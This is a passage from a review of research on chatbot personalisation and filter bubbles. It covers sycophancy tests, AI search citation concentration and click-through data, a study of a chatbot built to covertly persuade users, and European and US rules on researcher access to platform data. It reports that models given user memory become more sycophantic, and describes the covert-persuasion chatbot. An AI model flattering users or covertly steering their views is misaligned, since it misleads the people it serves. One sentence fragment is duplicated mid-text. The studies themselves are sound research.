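Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether access to a user's past conversations makes models more sycophantic, meaning that they agree excessively with users or mirror their views. The 38 participants, all American students, used a research chatbot for two weeks and asked it 90 questions each on average. They rated political explanations that models had written with and without access to their conversations. Access made the explanations reflect a student's views more closely only when the model had inferred those views correctly, and the increase was then 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the views at least roughly for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

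The team also tested personal advice, using software to judge whether a reply was too agreeable. Giving a model a memory profile of the user raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so some of what looks like personalisation may come from having a long conversation.

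In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up ChatGPT accounts with Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines, then asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers to the Republican accounts mentioned the economy and local matters more often, while answers to the Democratic accounts more often mentioned democracy and global matters. The researchers struggled to get ChatGPT to save these opinions to its memory. It stored nothing after they had repeated their statements up to ten times, and saved an opinion on abortion only after a discussion of eight messages. With so few accounts and questions, it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

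Chance is a much bigger problem in audits of chatbots than in the early audits of Google, where two identical browsers got almost the same results. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put 80 Italian shopping questions to GPT, Gemini and Perplexity, ten times in each set-up. Some of the questions began with a short description of the buyer, such as their stage of life and attitude to price. When the question and buyer stayed the same, the Jaccard overlap between the sources of two answers was only 0.23 to 0.39. With different buyers it was 0.07 to 0.08 lower, so changing the buyer affected the sources less than repeating the question did. For two answers with five sources each, an overlap of 0.30 means they share about 2.3 sources, and an overlap of 0.22 means they share about 1.8.

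Much of the buyer's influence came through the web searches the systems wrote, which often included words about price if the buyer was careful with money. When Monaco and colleagues accounted for differences between these searches, the effect of changing the buyer fell to between 0.01 and 0.035.

These buyers were invented, but for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to put the same questions to their own accounts. When the researchers asked the underlying models to recommend five companies, with no user history, Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in real users' accounts. For all nine recommendation questions, answers varied more across real users than they did without user history.

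Personalisation may not explain the whole gap, because the apps could differ from the bare models in other ways, such as the hidden instructions a company adds. Testing new accounts in the same apps would have helped to separate the effect of personalisation from these other differences. Still, the results suggest that without personalisation everyone may get much the same answer. Monaco and colleagues found a similar pattern. The systems favoured well-known brands, and two of the three buyer descriptions significantly weakened that preference.

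These findings all concern differences between users. Each person in the company test got five names either way, and none of these studies tracked someone's answers for months to see whether they covered fewer subjects or viewpoints than a new account's answers would. There is still no direct evidence on whether chatbot memory narrows what a person learns.

### Fewer sources per answer

Researchers have more evidence about the sources that AI search cites, although most of it comes from questions sent without any user history. Huang and colleagues sent 11,000 real search queries to several systems, including Google and GPT-4o mini with web search. AI Overviews appeared for 58% of them.

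| | Google results | AI Overviews | GPT with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per answer | 9–10 | 7.0 (mean) | 3 (median) |
| Share from social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Share from encyclopedias and reference sites | about 10% | about 10% | 27.3% |

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports a similar gap, with AI search citing an average of 4.3 web pages per answer and conventional search listing 10.3 per page of results.

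AI search as a whole may still draw on a wider range of sites than ordinary search. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), 89% of the sites in Google's ordinary results were among the million most popular, compared with 81% to 86% for the AI systems. Fewer than half of the links in AI Overviews overlapped with Google's top ten results. A system can use many sites even if each reader sees only a few, for example when 1,000 people each get three sources that differ from person to person.

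Measures of concentration need a baseline too. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.68 for the sites that four AI search engines cited, so a few sites got a large share of the citations. But *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) points out that conventional search also concentrates news on a few popular outlets. Ownership can also matter. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), Baidu owned most of the sources that appeared most often in its Chinese-language summaries.

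Huang and colleagues coined the term "answer bubble" for the different pictures that systems give in answer to the same question. They did not measure personalisation, and everyone who uses the same system could be in the same answer bubble, so it is not a filter bubble in the usual sense.

### What people click when Google writes a summary

The number of sources on a page matters less if nobody opens them. The best evidence on whether people do comes from a user-side panel, described in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). An app recorded the addresses of the web pages that 900 American adults visited in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. Summaries appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words, compared with 8% of searches with one or two.

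| After visiting the results page | With AI summary | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

For every 1,000 visits to search pages with an AI summary, people clicked on results or cited sources about 90 times, compared with 150 times for pages without one. People may search for different things when a summary appears, such as quick facts that need no further reading. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that the differences remained after accounting for the form of the query and each person's habits. They don't claim that the summaries caused the differences, because the study didn't assign summaries at random.

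The app recorded the addresses of pages but not their contents, so the researchers had to run every search again in April to see which ones produced a summary. Some people will have seen a summary that was gone by April, and others will have seen none where one appeared later. If these errors were random, the true gap in clicks is probably larger than the measured one. The repeated searches also can't show whether Google wrote different summaries for different people. A plug-in like Robin, which saved what each person saw, would avoid both problems.

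The summaries did not obviously draw on a narrower set of sites than ordinary results did. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the summaries' sources and 17% of ordinary results, and news sites supplied 5% of both. But someone who reads only the summary gets a single text written in one voice, whichever sites it cites.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

If people rely on a chatbot's wording, its owner could try to influence them without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this concern in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built their own chatbot and let people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's version argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever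 the subject came up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

| | Eight covert weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

The 1-point shift has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it could easily be zero, although the more precise measure in the first row just reached statistical significance. For comparison, people who switched to X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, though on different issues.

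The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered its message, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. A feed can show a political post to someone who came to look at holiday photographs, but people notice when a chatbot changes the subject.

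The rarity of the message doesn't fully explain the small effect, since the estimated effect on people who did receive it was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits created more opportunities for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest opportunities, but were no more persuaded. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

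The comparison also favours the open conversation, because people answered the survey immediately after it. In a separate test where the chatbot praised social media, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.2 standard deviations by then, several times the covert effect.

These results count against the idea that small, hidden nudges from a chatbot soon add up to a large change. Weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. Some people in the covert group also noticed the slant, as the group was slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

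The experiment did not test other kinds of influence. Its chatbot argued against users, whereas one that created a filter bubble would agree with them or leave out what they might dislike. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, so a company that trained a model to persuade, or fed it biased sources, might have a larger effect. The researchers expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. An effect could also take years to build, or grow as people come to trust the system. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that, over five days of conversations about relationships, how useful people found a chatbot and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The study did not measure the range of information people received.

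### How researchers can capture conversations

Wang and colleagues used the simplest method, asking participants to paste questions into their own chatbots and copy the replies into a survey. The replies reflect the products people use and what those chatbots remember about them, but they only cover questions the researchers wrote. The team stopped at 13 questions because people dropped out of longer surveys.

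Researchers can study people's own questions by asking them to export and donate their chat history, as TikTok users donate their viewing history. An export can include conversations from both phones and computers. It may not show which memories or hidden instructions shaped a reply, or which sources the system read but left out.

A browser plug-in can save a chatbot's answer and its links as displayed and record whether the user clicks a link. Chatbots display their answers a few words at a time, so the plug-in has to wait until the text is complete. A tool that takes one snapshot when the page opens, as WebTrack does, could miss the answer altogether.

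Jain and colleagues and Velez and colleagues avoided these gaps by building their own chatbots, which gave them a full record. A new chatbot, however, starts with no information about its users. Velez and colleagues partly solved this by asking people who already used AI to bring a description of their preferences written by their usual chatbot. Participants may also hold back when researchers can read everything, although only six of Jain and colleagues' 38 students deleted any exchanges, 14 in total.

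A plug-in could provide the missing evidence on narrowing if it also asked the chatbot each of Tom's questions several times from a new account. Those replies would differ somewhat by chance. If Tom's own reply differed from them by more than they differed from each other, that would suggest personalisation. Over several months, the researchers could compare the range of sources and viewpoints in Tom's replies with the range in the new account's. They would have to keep the extra questions out of Tom's account, because the chatbot might store them in its memory.

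Such a panel could also detect slants that other checks miss. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could catch covert persuasion by regularly asking chatbots the same questions, since a slant has to appear in the answers. But if a company slanted only the answers it gave to certain users, a test with new accounts could miss it.

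## Law, consent and platform resistance: who is allowed to look

A panel that recorded people's chatbot conversations would collect some of the most private things they write. Every user-side study raises a similar privacy problem, because researchers have to monitor people to find out how companies monitor them. Bodo and colleagues call this "tracking the trackers", and point out that researchers need more data than any single tracker does. A news site can personalise Maria's front page using only what she does on that site, but a researcher also has to know what she reads everywhere else to tell whether the site has narrowed her news.

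### What European law requires of a panel

Bodo and colleagues designed their plug-in, Robin, under the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which each member state put into its own law. In May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies directly in every member state, replaced the Directive. The GDPR kept the Directive's main duties but made several easier for researchers to meet.

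A panel's hardest legal duty is to obtain explicit consent. Browsing records can reveal political opinions and health, which are "special categories" of data under the law. Using such data is illegal unless an exception applies, and the only one available to Robin was the participant's explicit consent. A clause in the small print or an opt-out is not enough. Asking for explicit consent deters some participants, especially privacy-conscious ones, and a very detailed form can also confuse people. Bodo and colleagues responded by designing their form carefully and being open about what they recorded. The GDPR now lets national laws allow research on special categories without consent. Dutch law does so where asking would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but a panel can easily ask its own members. Installing a plug-in also requires consent under the e-Privacy Directive.

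Data minimisation means collecting no more than the purpose requires. The Directive banned "excessive" data, and the GDPR limits collection to what is "necessary". Researchers therefore lose anything they didn't know they would need, such as the advertisements beside an article. Robin used a whitelist and filters to limit what it collected. WebTrack's broader recording is harder to justify, though its researchers could point out that narrower recording would have missed most political pages.

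Researchers must also state their purpose in advance and keep to it, a duty called purpose limitation. This is difficult for a panel meant to serve many projects over several years, so Bodo and colleagues chose a broad wording, "research into the effects of personalized communication". The GDPR supports this approach by letting people consent to an area of research, because scientists often can't specify every question beforehand. It also generally treats further scientific use of lawfully collected data as compatible with the original purpose. Researchers still can't release the raw recordings publicly, but they can publish statistical tables that identify nobody.

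The fourth duty, storage limitation, requires researchers to delete identifiable data once they no longer need it. This conflicts with scientific practice, because critics may want to check a result years later. The Dutch universities' code of conduct told researchers to keep raw data for at least five years and make it available to other scientists on request. Robin's rule of deleting raw data five years after the last publication met the storage requirement but not the sharing requirement. The GDPR allows longer storage for research if suitable safeguards are in place, so the time limit is now less of a problem than sharing the data.

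Researchers must also keep the data secure, and Bodo and colleagues found that university systems often fell short of the legal standard. Robin therefore used encryption and outside storage. Replacing names with numbers also helps, but the result is still legally personal data if someone could reasonably trace it to a person. A browsing history makes this fairly easy. For example, a neighbour might recognise participant 417 if he regularly opens the staff page of one school and the fixtures of one village football club.

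### People who never agreed

A panel member can consent to a recording of their own feed, but not on behalf of the friends whose posts appear in it. If each of 1,600 panel members saw posts from 200 private individuals, with no overlap, the recordings would include 320,000 people who had never heard of the study. One of them might have posted about an illness, meaning only a small group of friends to see it.

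Filtering those posts out leaves gaps in the record, and classifying them inside the browser, as Rally did with news articles, makes the results impossible to check. Alternatively, the GDPR may allow a public university to process third parties' data without consent as part of its public task. The university need not contact each person if that would take disproportionate effort, but it still needs a separate exception for data about health or politics. Using such an exception is fairly easy to defend for a politician's public post, but much harder for the friend's post about an illness.

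### How platforms have resisted

In 2020, researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory released Ad Observer, a plug-in that copied the political advertisements volunteers saw on Facebook. It also recorded why Facebook had shown them each one, which Facebook's advertising archive did not fully reveal. Shortly before that year's presidential election, Facebook told the team to stop. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which cut off their access to its other research tools.

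Facebook argued that the plug-in collected data about people who had not consented, and that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obliged it to act. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose political ads were public anyway. The FTC's acting head of consumer protection wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

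AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, studied Instagram's feed using a plug-in that about 1,500 volunteers had installed. Early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook, Instagram's owner, told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Facebook's terms, which banned automated data collection. Facebook said the project also broke the GDPR because it received data about people who hadn't volunteered. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted such data on arrival. It ended the project that July because it feared a lawsuit it couldn't afford. Facebook denied having threatened to sue.

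Platforms have also withdrawn tools they used to provide. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which tracked public posts on its platforms (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). CrowdTangle's replacement, the Content Library, is open only to approved academic and non-profit researchers. X's largest data packages reportedly started at $42,000 a month. Its terms forbid scraping, the automated copying of pages, and since late 2024 they have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts someone views beyond the first million in a day. In 2017, when X was still called Twitter, Bodo and colleagues had named it as one of the more permissive sites.

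For research on filter bubbles, the actions against plug-ins probably matter more than the loss of CrowdTangle and Twitter's free data service. Those tools showed what people had posted and how others responded, but not what appeared in any particular person's feed.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal supports the platforms' privacy argument. A university researcher's app collected data from around 270,000 Facebook users and, through them, from up to 87 million people, most of whom had never installed it. The data then went to a political consultancy. When European regulators criticised TikTok's access rules in 2025, the company told TechInformed that loosening its safeguards would put Europe's transparency and privacy laws "in direct tension". It also said it had given almost 1,000 research teams access.

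Researchers answer that the risk calls for safeguards rather than a ban. Ad Observer collected far less data than the Cambridge Analytica app, and outsiders could inspect its code. Researchers also object to letting a company decide whether a study of that company is safe enough. This objection is stronger, because even a well-designed filter can fail, and an independent board could weigh that risk without a stake in the findings.

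 the first, because even a well-designed filter can fail, whereas an independent board could weigh that risk without having a stake in the findings.

### The United States: no right of access

American researchers have no general legal right to platform data, and a platform can sue those who collect it themselves for breach of its terms or, in some cases, for violating computer-crime law. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped the site for a critical report. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. But a small team threatened with a lawsuit may abandon its project long before a judge considers the case.

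A "safe harbour" would protect researchers from such lawsuits if they followed set rules on privacy and worked in the public interest. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook in 2018 to write one into its terms, without success. Senators later proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would have given approved researchers access to data, but the version introduced in 2023 expired without a vote by the full Senate.

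In May 2024, Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts Amherst sued Meta to establish that a browser extension he planned to release, Unfollow Everything 2.0, was legal. The extension would unfollow all of a user's friends, groups and Pages on Facebook, leaving the feed empty. Users could also choose to share data for a study of how this affected them. Zuckerman sued before releasing it because Facebook had forced the developer of a similar, earlier tool to withdraw it. The case relied on a part of Section 230, the American law on online liability, that protects people who provide tools for blocking objectionable material.

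In November 2024 the judge dismissed *Zuckerman v. Meta* because the tool did not yet exist, leaving Zuckerman free to sue again. Researchers in this position have to build the software first and accept the legal risk. Even a victory might not have helped most plug-in panels, because Zuckerman's argument fits an extension that removes posts from a feed, like those in the reranking experiments, much better than one that only records them.

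### Europe's two routes to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to obtain data from platforms, which US law does not. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. These services must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections and public debate, and give researchers data (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

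Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. They apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. For internal data, they need a regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers". In its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants to check first whether public data would be enough.

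Suppose Dutch researchers want to know which videos TikTok considered for users' feeds but did not show. They apply through an EU website to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform is established. TikTok is established in Ireland, so the Irish regulator decides, and the Dutch one can only give an initial assessment. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, although they can work outside it, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

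If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request". The platform can ask for changes, and the dispute may go to mediation. The regulator can withdraw access if researchers break the conditions, according to Mondaq.

The details come from a delegated act, a set of supplementary rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2025. It lists examples of data that researchers may request, including individual users' exposure histories, the data used to personalise recommendations and the results of companies' experiments. In principle, this covers almost everything that user-side researchers can't see. But Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the supplementary rules formally define "data", and argues that platforms use this gap to offer predefined, aggregated datasets. A table of average exposure by country, for example,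 couldn't show whether any one person's feed had narrowed.

The Act also requires large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling, which researchers can use as a baseline. However, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), advise platforms to stop collecting data for profiling while someone uses that option. A participant who switched to it for a month and then switched back might get a personalised feed based on old data. Researchers would do better to compare the two feeds at the same moment or assign them to different people.

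### How access works in late 2026

The vetted route opened on 28 October 2025, and one team applied for TikTok data that day through the Dutch regulator. The team received Ireland's refusal on 19 February 2026, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The application had failed on five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not proved that it qualified for vetted status or given enough detail about its independence from commercial interests and its security arrangements. Two of its members had earlier taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience probably does not fully explain the refusal.

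*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the Commission and national regulators met the platforms in May 2026, almost seven months after the route opened, to help launch the first requests. There is still little public evidence of what successful applicants receive. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS told a conference that September that Article 40 was helpful but not a perfect solution.

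Enforcement has gone further on public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under Article 40* explains that X breached the rules by interpreting eligibility too strictly, handling applications poorly, tightly limiting the amount of data, and banning independent collection. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision establishes that platforms can't use prices to restrict research, reject people because of their affiliation or location, or use contracts to forbid scraping.

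X has since promised eligible researchers free access, faster decisions and terms that don't prohibit scraping public data. The European Commission accepted this plan in July 2026 and gave X until January 2027 to carry it out. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit.

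In October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. It suspected that their procedures for researcher access were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). On 30 November 2026 Meta settled another part of its case by agreeing to simplify how users report illegal content and appeal the removal of posts. The findings on researcher access remained unresolved, according to Stanciuc's *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (2026).

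Article 40 may also help researchers study chatbots. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, and the duties begin four months after a company is notified. Researchers could then ask for information that an exported conversation may leave out, such as which stored memories influenced an answer.

Britain has no working equivalent. An expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers there still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

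### Would platform data replace the panels?

If Article 40 worked as written, platform data would be better than a plug-in for several purposes, because it would cover phones, everyone who uses the service and the posts that ranking removed. Knott and colleagues had already tried to arrange such access by agreement. In 2022 the American and New Zealand governments announced a pilot with Twitter and Microsoft to test software that would let outsiders study company data without compromising users' privacy. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter was announced as Knott and colleagues' report went to press. A legal right should be more durable than a voluntary arrangement, which depends heavily on who owns the company.

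But each platform holds only its own part of a person's experience cocoon. To combine the parts, researchers would have to match Maria's accounts across services, and she would probably have to consent to that, as she would to a plug-in.

Researchers also need a way to check the data that platforms supply. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that figures in a Facebook dataset for researchers didn't match a report the company had published. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose politics it could not infer, which it called an error. Giglietto could detect the error only because Facebook had released two sets of figures, and a mistake that affected both would have gone unnoticed.

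Even a small panel of volunteers could provide an independent check on a platform's data. Suppose a plug-in records 200 public posts in the volunteers' feeds, and the platform's supposedly complete exposure records for the same people contain only 170 of them. The platform has left out about 15% of what the volunteers saw, or between 10% and 20% allowing for chance if the posts are a random sample. If most of the missing posts are political, any measure of political variety based on the platform's data is suspect. The panel could reveal this problem even if it did not represent the whole population. Posts that appear only in the platform's data are weaker evidence of an error, because volunteers may have seen them on their phones, where the plug-in would not have recorded them.

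A panel that is already running can also record sudden changes, such as those Meta made to its feed around the 2020 election. A researcher seeking vetted access has to apply, reveal the research question to the company and wait about 80 working days for a decision, by which time an election campaign may be over.

The law protects this kind of checking less clearly than it protects scraping. Article 40's first route covers publicly accessible data. A politician's post is public, but its position in Tom's X feed is not, so a platform might argue that its terms can still forbid a plug-in from recording that position. For apps used mainly on phones, an independent check would require recording screens, because the company itself produces the files that users donate.
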